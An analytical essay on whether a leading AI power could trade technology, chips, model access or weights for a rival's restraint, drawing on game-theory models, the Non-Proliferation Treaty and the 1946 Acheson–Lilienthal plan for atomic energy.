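Technology differs from cash because a follower that receives it may become better at racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader trades technical knowledge for restraint. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they are not building bombs. The paper is a draft for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It is marked preliminary and does not seem to have appeared in a journal.

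In their model, two states each hold units of AI knowledge, and one starts with more. In every period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a new unit but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Eventually a discovery brings "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race, but neither state knows in advance how many units this will take. The winner then benefits in every later period, while the loser is harmed. After each round of research, the leading state can give the other any number of its extra units.

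A state that alone holds a unit of knowledge gets its full value, and if both states hold it, they split the value equally. When the leader shares a unit, it therefore loses exactly what the follower gains. As in the worked example, the gains from a deal have to come from elsewhere, mainly from savings on research and fewer accidents.

Under the deal, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the follower one unit of older knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader does not share the final discovery that brings transformative AI. If the leader fails to share after a discovery, or the follower does any research, the deal ends permanently and both go back to competing. Accidents become rarer because only the leader is experimenting, and the follower receives technology that the leader has already tested.

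Stafford and Trager find that a deal is easiest when the follower is hopelessly far behind, if ordinary AI advances, the ones that come before the final breakthrough, are worth little. A distant follower then either gives up without getting anything in return or accepts a deal. Even when the leader is very far ahead, it may keep sharing if it is worried enough about accidents in the follower's laboratories.

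If ordinary advances are worth more, the follower will do research to obtain them even when it has almost no chance of winning the final prize. A leader that is far ahead no longer fears losing and would rather keep its discoveries to itself. A deal is then possible only when the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large, a pattern called the Goldilocks effect. If ordinary advances are worth even more, no deal is possible, whatever the size of the gap.

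In one of their numerical cases, both states keep the deal when the follower is two units behind. At one unit behind, the follower prefers to race, and at three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing. Reducing the cost of losing from four periods' research spending to one makes the follower willing to give up the final prize at any distance, but it also makes the deal impossible, because the leader no longer minds a race enough to share technology to avoid it. Higher stakes can therefore help cooperation. In the worked example, higher stakes did not change the width of the range because the leader was certain to share, whereas here the leader must find sharing worthwhile again after every discovery.

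If withholding technology widens a gap that was already large enough for a deal, the leader may lose its reason to keep any bargain. If the follower was too close to accept a deal, withholding may instead open up the gap that makes one possible. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July 2026 workshop paper that also ties signatories' incentives to the gap between the leader and the runner-up, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Stafford and Trager measure the gap in units of knowledge that can't be converted to months, so we can't use their model to judge whether seven months is too little, too much or about right.

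### Why not just pay the follower?

Stafford and Trager also tried a version in which the leader pays with money. The follower gains no technology while the leader continues to advance, so the follower's threat to start racing again weakens until the leader can stop paying without consequences. The follower foresees this and plans to leave the deal shortly before that point. The leader foresees that too and plans to stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning repeats until neither side would enter the deal at all.

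In the model, trading technology for restraint leaves both sides better off when ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is probably far off. Sharing knowledge can work then because it keeps the follower close enough to resume the race. In other conditions, only money works. Another advantage of money is that an unexpected event becomes less likely to bring the follower back into the race as the gap grows.

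The paper mentions in a footnote that the leader could let the follower use a technology without explaining how it works. The paper does not model this, but such revocable access seems closer to money than to knowledge. A follower that used the leader's systems and did no research of its own would probably fall further behind, and its threat to resume research would weaken.

They also tested what happens when one side can't see what the other is doing. In one version, the follower can do research in secret and save up its discoveries, but an accident would expose it. For some values of the parameters, the follower gains by cheating, and the leader, expecting this, never offers a deal. For other values, the follower has no reason to cheat even if nobody could catch it, because its own research would cost money and it receives the leader's discoveries anyway.

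In another version, the follower can't tell whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader shares a unit of knowledge on a fixed schedule. This sometimes works, but it can fail through bad luck. If the leader goes too long without a discovery, it has nothing left to share, and the follower can't tell whether the leader has run out or broken its promise. These results are encouraging about imperfect monitoring, though the authors never consider a case where neither side can observe what the other is doing.

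The authors admit that they do not know how to measure a unit of research in practice. They suggest that the leader might share everything it had discovered up to a certain date, or release particular milestones on a schedule. They leave out war, sabotage, and choices about how much care to take over safety, and they count only the welfare of the two competitors. They say humanity might do better with a complete ban on some research for the most dangerous technologies, and they draw no firm policy conclusions.

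Another major limitation for international control is that, in both this model and the worked example, the leader keeps developing AI until it reaches the breakthrough, which is dangerous only through the power it gives the winner. Both describe a leader compensating a follower for staying out of its way, while international control would limit the leader as well. Neither should give much comfort to someone who thinks the main danger is building transformative AI at all, whoever does it.

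Improving the follower's technology is not always safer, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that when the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A transfer that closed the gap could therefore cause the behaviour the leader wanted to prevent. The deal in the earlier paper avoids this by holding the gap constant, which a real leader might find hard to do.

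### The non-proliferation treaty

Stafford and Trager offer the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as evidence that such bargains can work. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop nuclear weapons technology from reaching states without it. Many of those states, including allies of both superpowers, objected that this would permanently divide countries into those with the bomb and those without. Some had bargaining power because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could build a bomb within a decade.

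The superpowers revised the draft. In the final treaty, all parties promise to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and inspections must not hamper this exchange. The authors see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect, because the states without the bomb were close enough to getting it to deserve a concession, but most were not so close that they would refuse one.

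Some historians reject this reading. Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager quote, argues that the United States was not committed to helping states that renounced the bomb, and was willing to share nuclear technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager answer that the promise of help was still essential to getting the treaty accepted, whatever the United States intended. They seem right about the negotiations, since the states without the bomb asked for these provisions and got them.

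The effects on proliferation are less clear. Some of the cited studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help became more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that most major suppliers began to require membership of non-proliferation agreements after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, and that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join. Security guarantees also helped, so the offer of technology doesn't fully explain why only nine countries have the bomb today.

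The treaty is also a poor guide to bargains between close rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union made a joint offer to weaker countries, and both kept their own arsenals. This is some evidence that a leader can trade technology for restraint from states well behind it, but much weaker evidence about whether Washington could have made such a trade with Moscow in 1945, or could make one with Beijing now.

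### Why states seldom reward their rivals

If trades like these can benefit both sides, it is surprising that governments do not offer them more often. Political scientists long neglected the question. Baldwin complained in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971) that his colleagues discussed power almost entirely in terms of punishment. He tried to define rewards properly but did not test whether they work.

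Baldwin counts something as a reward only if it leaves the target better off than the target expected to be when the attempt to influence it began. A man who expected a $200 bonus will not feel rewarded by $100. The side offering the reward can also lower the target's expectations first. In one of Baldwin's examples, a man rocks a boat and then offers to stop if his companion will row, an offer the companion values only because the boat is already rocking.

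Denial did the same thing in the worked example when it reduced the follower's chance of winning, and an offer to lift chip restrictions would work the same way. Baldwin adds that the two sides may see the same act differently. He notes that many Americans saw their foreign aid as a reward, while many recipient countries did not. A leader that relies on its own idea of what the follower should expect may badly misjudge the value of its offer.

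In *The trouble with carrots*, Drezner (1999) tried to explain why rewards are rare. He counts an offer as a carrot only if the sender wants a specific concession in return, which excludes gifts made in the hope of long-term influence. His examples of success include Germany paying the Soviet Union to withdraw its troops from East Germany, and American money helping to persuade Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan to give up the nuclear weapons on their territory. But Pakistan refused American aid that depended on its not testing nuclear weapons, and the United States tried and failed to use trade to change China's human rights practices.

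He attributes this partly to the commitment problem and the difficulty of checking what the other side has done. Under its 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea began receiving fuel oil and investment in two civilian reactors years before it had to admit inspectors to all its nuclear facilities. By late 1998 there were signs that it would not keep its side of the deal.

The other part is that a government expecting many more disputes with a rival does not want to strengthen it, even in return for something worthwhile now. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) presents a model of sanctions in which both sides consider future conflict as well as the immediate costs. Drezner argues that a government facing an adversary will therefore try pressure first and turn to rewards only if pressure fails. Byrnes roughly fits this pattern, since he tried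 leverage in London before he proposed atomic talks in Moscow, although he also took the German disarmament treaty to London.

Drezner tested his argument with statistics on American decisions to use rewards or pressure between 1950 and 1992, and by comparing two countries that tried to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1975 the United States used sanctions against South Korea, its ally, but in 1994 it offered inducements to North Korea, its enemy. Earlier help can give a sender something to take away, so an ally that depends on American support is easier to threaten than an enemy. A follower therefore has reason to be wary of a generous offer, because accepting it may make later threats more effective.

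Drezner calls his tests a "plausibility probe" and takes them as a warning against using rewards too readily in a crisis. His account may not show that rewards work badly, because if governments turn to them mostly after pressure has failed, the record will contain an unusual number of hard cases. His argument also allows for rewards between rivals who can observe each other's actions and have some way to ensure that breaking a promise harms the side that breaks it.

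Karl Mueller of RAND applies similar reasoning to AI in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks rewards may work better for Washington with countries other than China, at least in the near term. He says rewards work best when the benefits continue and depend on good behaviour. He also points out that sharing technology can reduce a rival's suspicion while increasing its ability to attack.

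Mueller raises another possibility not covered by the models. China might be content to let the Americans reach the most advanced AI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. A follower with that plan would lose little by promising not to race. The leader would be giving up technology in exchange for restraint it could have had anyway, and the follower would still get much of the benefit of advanced AI.

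### More players, unequal beliefs and politics at home

A deal with one follower is worth much less if another keeps racing. Suppose that in the worked example the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning, one follower has 20 per cent and a second has 10. The danger lasts as long as anyone is racing against the leader. If the first follower drops out and its chance is divided between the other two in proportion to their own, the leader's chance rises to 87.5 per cent. That gain is worth 17.5 to the leader, which still has to pay for a race and live with the danger. The first follower wants at least 10. The range for a deal is therefore 10 to 17.5, a width of 7.5, compared with 40 when one deal ended the race.

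Having more competitors also weakens each one's own reasons for caution. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race among several AI laboratories. Each laboratory bears only part of the danger its speed creates but gets the whole benefit of finishing early and a better chance of winning. It therefore needs a stronger reason to slow down than the industry would if all the laboratories chose a common pace. Someone would still win the prize at a common pace, but speeding up together would give no laboratory an advantage over the others.

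*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) examines what happens if the loser gets a share of the prize. Call this share s, the value of the prize V, the chance that development goes safely π, and the fixed cost of going first I. Going first is better than coming second only if

V > I / ((1 − 2s)π).

If I is 10, π is 0.8 and the loser gets nothing, a laboratory prefers to be first once the prize is worth more than 12.5. That threshold rises to 25 if the loser gets a quarter of the prize, and to 62.5 if the loser gets two-fifths. The cost of a disaster does not appear in the formula because it falls on both laboratories whichever is first. Fear of disaster might persuade them to sign an agreement, but in this model it does not make second place more attractive. The paper also notes that having few laboratories makes partners easier to find and violations easier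 to see, although each deal still takes work to set up and verify.

Unequal beliefs about the danger affect who gets the better terms. In the two-player example, the range is 20 to 50 if only the leader believes in the danger, and 10 to 40 if only the follower does. A frightened leader will give up more and a frightened follower will accept less, so both have a reason to understate their worry. Each may then conclude that the other sees nothing to negotiate about.

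Disagreement about who is likely to win can prevent a deal. Suppose the leader thinks the follower has a 10 per cent chance of winning, while the follower thinks its own chance is 60 per cent. The leader will give up no more than 30 and the follower will accept no less than 40, so they cannot agree. With the original costs and danger, a deal is possible only if their estimates are no more than 40 percentage points apart. If neither believes in the danger, the limit falls to 20 points. Two governments that both fear disaster can therefore reach a deal despite a larger disagreement about who will win.

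Both models treat each state as a single person with one set of interests. A president who would offer up to 50 for his country may also expect to lose support at home by making the deal. If he values that loss at 15, he will offer no more than 35. If the other side's ruler expects to lose 30 by appearing to surrender, he will not accept less than 40, and the two cannot agree even though a deal would benefit both countries. Truman had reason to worry about losing support at home in September 1945, given public opposition to sharing atomic secrets.

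Companies would have their own interests in an AI agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* expects those with money at stake to work hard to meet whatever condition would lift the limits, even if the danger had not fallen. It also warns that others might try to keep the limits in place after AI development became safe.

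## How frontier AI differs from atomic energy as a bargaining asset

The US government owned the atomic bomb in 1945, so Truman could offer or withhold it without a company's consent. Private companies own today's frontier AI models. Zaidi and Dafoe noted this difference in 2021. They also wrote that AI was more public than atomic science had been, more useful to the economy, and harder to monitor. They added that its dangers were harder to grasp and that its strategic value had no obvious limit.

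Some of the list is out of date. By 2026 developers were withholding some of their most capable models from public release, and the US government had ordered one company to cut off foreign users. The table compares atomic energy at the time of the first talks with frontier AI in late 2026. Its last two columns show how each difference affects a leader bargaining with AI instead of the bomb.

| Feature | Atomic energy, 1945–46 | Frontier AI, late 2026 | Sharing | Withholding |
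|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The US government | Companies, subject to government orders | Harder | Somewhat weaker, because firms want to sell |
| Copying | Ideas spread easily, plants and ore did not | Weights spread like any other file | Harder for weights | Weaker if weights leak |
| Lending and taking back | Impossible for knowledge, partly possible for fuel | Possible for access, impossible for weights | Easier | Stronger |
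| Civilian value | Mostly in the future | Already large | Easier, but restraint costs more | Stronger, but costs the leader sales |
| Visibility of progress | Secret work, then an unmistakable test | Visible data centres, hidden capabilities | Harder | Weaker, because its effect is hard to judge |
| Military value | One great step, levelling off much later | Rises with each version, no clear ceiling | Easier in instalments, harder as a final settlement | Stronger at the frontier |
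| Demonstrated danger | Two destroyed cities | Cyberattacks and laboratory tests | Harder | Weaker as a safety measure |
| Safe and dangerous uses | Partly separable by physical means | Often the same model | Harder | Weaker, because access for safe uses also supplies dangerous ones |
| Scarce inputs | Uranium | Advanced chips and the machines that make them | Easier, because owners can rent chips out | Stronger for some years |

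### What a leader can take back

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out how the United States might hand its atomic monopoly to an international authority. It divided the monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities. A physicist could pass on theory in conversation or in writing, and it could not then be taken back. Acheson's committee, which forwarded the report, estimated that the information needed for the first talks might save a well-equipped country as much as one year of a five-year effort to build a bomb. The United States could accept this because it would still have the plants, the stocks of material and the operating experience. The plan therefore disclosed theory first and the design of the bomb last.

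With AI, access to the finished model is the easiest thing to share, because a developer can meter it and end it without explaining how the model works. Handing over the weights is much riskier. A country that learned atomic theory in 1946 still faced years of building, whereas one that receives a frontier model's weights needs only suitable computers to run it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) also contrasts the rare materials and complex infrastructure that fission requires with how cheaply models spread once their weights are released. Sharing weights is as irrevocable as sharing the atomic secret, but it gives the recipient far more at once. Anyone who steals the weights gains the same capability, and the leader gets nothing in return.

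The United States can cut off foreign access to a frontier AI model and later allow it again, which it could never have done with the design of the bomb. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals on national security grounds. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every user, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that the government lifted the controls eighteen days later, on 30 June.

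The episode also makes such access less attractive to a follower. The order applied to allies as well as rivals, and no foreign government had broken a promise. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models marks a reversal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the move disproportionate. A country that builds its services on an American model must now expect that Washington may cut it off for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. The power to end access protects a leader against a follower that cheats, but also makes it easy for the leader to break its own word.

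Ending access may not take back all of the benefit, either. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained a model on the outputs of Western models, which their developers had forbidden. They give no source for this, and they say the AI model Claude wrote most of the section in which the claim appears. But the method is plausible, and a follower that trained its own model this way would keep part of the benefit after losing access.

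The consultants of 1946 designed something like revocable access. Their international authority would own all material that could fuel a reactor or a bomb and lease it to countries in a "denatured" form, mixed with substances that made it unsuitable for bombs but still usable as fuel. Power reactors would use up the fuel, so countries would have to keep asking for more. A country could still seize the material it had leased, and Barnard and colleagues thought it might then need two or three years to make a few weapons from one reactor's fuel. When an AI developer closes a customer's account, the customer keeps nothing comparable.

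### Chips in place of uranium

The board thought control was feasible largely because nobody could make atomic energy without uranium. If only the international authority could lawfully mine it, any other mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not need to find out what the ore was for. Advanced chips give no such clear warning, because companies everywhere have lawful uses for them. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear record. She reports several limits to the analogy, including that chips, unlike uranium, emit no radiation for inspectors to detect, and that a release of trained weights can undermine controls on hardware.

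Chips are in one respect easier to withhold than uranium. The Soviet Union solved its uranium shortage by prospecting, but chips have to be manufactured, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best ones, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. AI Frontiers' commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* describes this supply chain but concludes that AI has no input that a group of countries can keep from everyone else. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling, better algorithms that reduce the need for chips, and the likelihood that Chinese companies will eventually learn to make their own. These are good reasons to doubt that denial can last, but a leader can still bargain with temporary control of an input if the follower would make concessions to avoid the delay.

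Unlike uranium, chips can also be used by a customer in another country. Since October 2022 American companies have typically needed a licence to sell advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on chips abroad. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI Technology* (2026) describes a Singapore-based firm, Megaspeed, that supplied Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that the US government announced a rule against such remote access on 16 November 2026.

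Renting chips undermines a ban on selling them, but it also gives the leader something new to offer. The leader could let a follower use chips for a month and then end access, whereas it can't take back chips it has sold. The rental is only partly revocable, though, because a customer can use the chips to train a model and keep the weights.

### A technology that already has customers

In 1946, American negotiators could offer mostly future benefits. The consultants expected atomic power plants to prove workable within a few years, and they had high hopes for radioactive materials in medicine and research. But they saw no chance of licensing safe power reactors for several years, because there would not be enough fuel. Uranium had few commercial uses, so strict control of the mines would have done industry little harm.

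AI was already a major economic technology when Zaidi and Dafoe made their list. A leader can therefore promise benefits that begin as soon as an agreement takes effect, and can do immediate harm by refusing them. But its own companies lose customers when it refuses. According to NPR, Nvidia's former chief executive personally lobbied Trump to loosen the limits on chip sales to China. A follower that sees such lobbying may wait for the restrictions to weaken instead of conceding.

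Countries will also want more in return for limiting frontier AI because of its civilian value. Agreeing to limits may mean giving up growth in much of the economy, whereas a country that gave up atomic weapons in 1946 would have lost a weapon and some uncertain future benefits. The leading AI country would face the same loss if the limits applied to it too.

Private ownership also makes frontier AI harder for a government to bargain with. Truman had no private owner to deal with when he considered what to tell Stalin about the atomic bomb. Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, described a handful of companies as far ahead of any comparable work in government. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that these companies can now change global security faster than states can write rules for them. The order of June 2026 shows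 that a government can still make a company stop supplying a model, but making it supply one on the government's terms seems harder. Harris and Cho describe a dispute in which Anthropic asked the Defense Department not to use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the department moved to label it a supply-chain risk. One court has permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another.

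### Separating safe uses from dangerous ones

Sharing a technology is safer if the leader can hand over only the harmless part. Barnard and colleagues based their whole plan on this idea. They called an activity dangerous if it helped solve any of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into explosive material, and making the weapon. An international authority would carry out all the dangerous activities itself. Countries and companies could do the rest, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine.

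Safe and dangerous activities were not as sharply divided as they seemed. Chemists and engineers could remove the denaturing substances, though this would take a large plant and considerable skill. The safe power reactors would also need fuel made in dangerous ones, which would have to produce about one kilowatt for every kilowatt the safe reactors produced. In a later statement that accompanies *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (the usual name for the consultants' plan), a group of scientists wrote that the public had misunderstood how much safety denaturing could provide. The board itself expected the line between safe and dangerous to move as the science advanced.

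Still, crossing that line would have taken years of conspicuous work. In AI, the line is often software that makes a model refuse certain requests. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), the June order followed reports that officials had found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's new models. Dodge and Hochberg give the example of one model that writes a legal brief, writes a fraudulent email and helps design proteins on the same day, with no change that an inspector could see. A developer can repair a broken safeguard on a model it runs on its own servers, but not on copies of a model whose weights it has given away.

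Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that having both civilian and military uses does not in itself prevent an agreement on a technology. They think it matters more how easily states can tell the uses apart and how deeply the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. In their study of 24 technologies, arms control failed to emerge for almost all of those that were widespread and had uses that were hard to tell apart. AI models seem to belong in that group. The prospects are less poor for the large chip clusters that train them. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that outsiders can see the clusters' buildings and power supplies, although one cluster may do commercial, intelligence and military work. An agreement may therefore have a better chance if it limits the training of models rather than their use.

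### What others can see

American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, and even then some senior officials in Washington did not believe the evidence. An essay for the Modern War Institute points out that there is no comparable way to detect advances in AI, and that neither side may know when the other has built a superintelligent system.

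This contrast matters less to a bargain than it may seem, because the filters detected a bomb that the Soviet Union had already finished. A leader that makes concessions in return for restraint needs to see work in progress. Visible data centres may help with that, but it is harder to judge what the systems inside them can do.

The growing secrecy of AI companies makes this problem worse. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Outsiders learned of this ability because the company chose to announce it. A follower that suspects the leader is holding back something much better cannot easily tell what an offer of access is worth.

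The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 argued that other governments would need to know enough about atomic energy to recognise that nothing relevant was missing, so the United States would have to reveal some secrets to begin the talks. An AI developer can demonstrate a model through its own servers while revealing much less about how it built the model, but it still cannot prove that it has no better one.

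Hiroshima and Nagasaki had convinced everyone that the bomb was dangerous. A comparison of the two technologies in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) noted that AI had not yet caused mass deaths. The evidence that AI is dangerous has grown since. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. Dodge and Hochberg put the number of successful intrusions at roughly four. Because people directed the campaign, it is much better evidence of misuse than of AI escaping human control.

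Governments that doubt the danger have less to gain from an agreement, as the worked example showed. But a dramatic demonstration of the danger would not necessarily help. Stalin made the bomb his highest priority two weeks after Hiroshima, and a government that reads about Mythos may decide to build a similar system.

### Instalments and final settlements

A country with one old atomic bomb is in a very different position from a country with none. Truman had no older, weaker bomb that he could safely have given Stalin. The AI Frontiers commentary contrasts atomic weapons with AI, whose military value increases gradually as systems improve. A leader in AI can therefore make small concessions. It might share last year's system and keep this year's, much as the leader in Stafford and Trager's model shares its older discoveries.

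But a final settlement may be harder. The value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no such plateau for AI, and that judgement still looks sound. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. If an AI race could end in a lasting monopoly, neither side would have the same reason to stop at parity. The country that was behind might also refuse older technology offered in stages, because it would give no protection from the country that won. The AI Frontiers commentary accepts that superintelligence could bring such a sudden advantage, but regards this as unproven.

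This difference is mainly between AI today and atomic weapons in the later Cold War. In 1946 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could be sure of striking back with atomic weapons, because only the United States had any. American negotiators were deciding what to do with a temporary monopoly, and an AI leader today faces a similar choice.

### Does the nuclear comparison still help?

Dodge and Hochberg think both Washington and Beijing misunderstand AI when they treat it as a class of weapon. Traditional arms control counts weapons and caps their number. AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories, skilled people and electricity, and they argue that inspectors cannot count or cap it. They also expect China to cheat on any agreement. They note that some of the technology and trained people that countries gained under Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme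 for sharing civilian nuclear technology, ended up in weapons programmes. They conclude that the United States should deny China and its allies the inputs to AI as broadly as it can.

The AI Frontiers commentary also starts from the view that AI is a general-purpose technology, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It considers broad denial unworkable and recommends the kind of standards that international bodies already set for aviation and telecommunications. The two critiques disagree about whether anyone can control the inputs. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on them could last five to ten years. If so, the United States has something to bargain with, because it can block chips and offer to stop blocking them. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that stopping chips at friendly ports is much easier than inspecting data centres in China. That is a serious objection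 to a treaty that limits Chinese computing power, but a weaker one to trading access for concessions that Washington can observe without inspectors.

Hatz replies to the critics that researchers often use the nuclear record for purposes that do not require the technologies to be alike. They draw on it for terms to describe rivalry between states, examples of failed policies, and evidence that governments have seriously considered radical proposals. The differences can also be instructive, because working out why uranium controls would fail for model weights teaches researchers something about the weights. Kissinger and Allison thought the differences at least as important as the similarities, but still considered the nuclear record the best guidance available.

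This answer is convincing where the comparison is about the structure of a bargain. In both cases, a leader with a temporary advantage wants restraint from a follower that may catch up, and what the leader offers in return may make the follower stronger. These similarities do not depend on the physics of fission. The criticism of counting and capping is persuasive against a treaty limiting the number of AI models, but it does not apply to Stimson's question of whether to approach a rival before the lead is gone, which involves no counting.

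The structure of the bargain may also differ. Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic", and he assumes that some deal would suit both sides without trying to prove it. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the interests of today's great powers were less sharply opposed than those of the United States and the Soviet Union had been, but that looks more doubtful after four years of chip controls. Hatz also reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the non-proliferation treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

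## What can be offered and how much power it transfers

In 1945 Truman could have offered Stalin little beyond scientific information, industrial know-how and a say in how the United States used its bombs. The leader in AI could offer many more things, which differ widely in how much they would strengthen the country receiving them. The table lists them roughly from the smallest transfer of power to the largest.

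| Offer | What the recipient gains | What the giver risks | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and finished products | Income, medicines, services | The recipient spends what it saves on its own AI | Only future payments and deliveries |
| Narrow models for medicine or defence | Better health care, protection from some attacks | The recipient turns a defensive tool to attack | Yes, if the giver runs the model |
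| Monitored access to older general models | Higher productivity in much of the economy | Some misuse, and copying from the outputs | Yes |
| Monitored access to the newest models | Nearly the same tools as the leader | Serious misuse, and faster AI research by the recipient | Yes, but not what the recipient has learned |
| Computing power for running models | Wide use of models it already has | Military use, or a switch to training | Yes if rented, not if sold |
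| Computing power for training | The means to build its own frontier models | A stronger competitor | Yes if rented, but the recipient keeps the models |
| Model weights | Full use of a model without the developer | Loss of safeguards, and further spread | No |
| A vote on how the leader builds and uses its systems | Protection from uses it fears | Delay, deadlock and lost votes | Only by breaking or leaving the agreement |

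### From money to model weights

The simplest offer is a share of the proceeds from AI. Clare and colleagues suggest cash transfers, shares in AI companies, or a global development fund. Owning shares would also give the recipient a reason to want the leader's companies to do well. A leader can also offer finished products, such as a drug that its AI systems helped discover, without revealing anything about the systems. The main risk is that a government that no longer has to pay for hospitals can spend the savings on chips.

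A narrow model does one job, so it is easier to test than a general model and less useful for anything else. Sharing some narrow models would also protect the giver. Clare and colleagues mention defensive cyber tools and systems that spot outbreaks in health data, since cyberattacks and epidemics cross borders. They also point out that the United States already shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions in orbit, despite the lack of trust. But it can be hard to limit a tool to defense, because a model that finds security flaws for defenders to repair can also find them for an attacker.

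The leader can adjust an offer of a general model by supplying one that is one or two generations old, blocking some kinds of request, limiting how fast the model runs or how many copies run at once, or monitoring how people use it. An old model is worth offering only if it is better than anything the recipient can get elsewhere. The newest model is a bigger concession because a follower could use it to speed up AI research and shorten the leader's lead.

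As of January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in China, Russia and some other countries. Beijing would therefore probably see access as a reward, but perhaps not a large one, because China has capable models of its own. In the poorest countries, the obstacle is infrastructure. Clare and colleagues report that only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, compared with about 90 per cent in Europe and the Americas. For many governments there, internet cables and electricity would be a better first offer than access to a chatbot.

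Computing power is more flexible than a finished model. A country can use it to train a new model, adapt an existing one or run models it already has. This flexibility makes it attractive to the recipient but harder for the giver to control. States could set up shared pools, as European countries share equipment at the physics laboratory CERN, or subsidise cloud computing.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge describes two chip designs that could give the seller more control. One would limit how fast chips can pass data to each other, so that a buyer could not link them into the large cluster that frontier training needs. The other would make a chip slow down or stop unless it regularly received an outside party's approval, which would let the seller disable chips after delivery. Both designs need more development,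 and a buyer may not want chips that a foreign government can switch off.

Limiting a country to running models may also hold it back less than it seems. Clare and colleagues note evidence that models do better at mathematics and reasoning when they use more computing power on each problem. A country with plenty of chips could therefore partly make up for having an older model.

Training compute transfers more power, but how much depends on whether the recipient also has researchers, data and knowledge of training methods. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. A shipment of training chips would do far less for most countries than for China, which already has companies working at or near the frontier.

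A leader cannot take back model weights once it has shared them. For allies, Belfield suggests a compromise in which a US-led project would send weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country. Monitors would watch for copying and for retraining that made the model dangerous. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships fuel to power stations. The comparison is imperfect because a licensed company would need only one delivery, whereas power stations need refuelling.

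A vote on how the leader builds and uses its systems gives the recipient no technology, but it lets the recipient block the leader's actions. Stimson's plan would have given Stalin a similar veto over the bomb. Belfield describes a technical version for AI, in which the chips for a training run would start only after every party had approved the run.

### The safest offers are the least persuasive

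Offering money, finished products, narrow models or old models is mostly benefit-sharing, while offering training chips, model weights or votes is power-sharing. Offering access to the newest models, or computing power for running models, can be either, depending on what the recipient already has and how tightly the leader controls the supply.

A leader will usually prefer to share benefits, because doing so leaves its lead intact and it can stop if the other side cheats. But a close rival that gives up its frontier programme loses both income and protection against a leader that might one day use AI to threaten it. Cheap medicine and a well-monitored chatbot can replace only the income. The leader can make an offer safer for itself by supplying an older model, monitoring its use and keeping the power to end access, but each of these makes the offer less valuable to the rival. If the leader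 instead offers something that would protect the rival, such as model weights, it may create the competitor it hoped to avoid.

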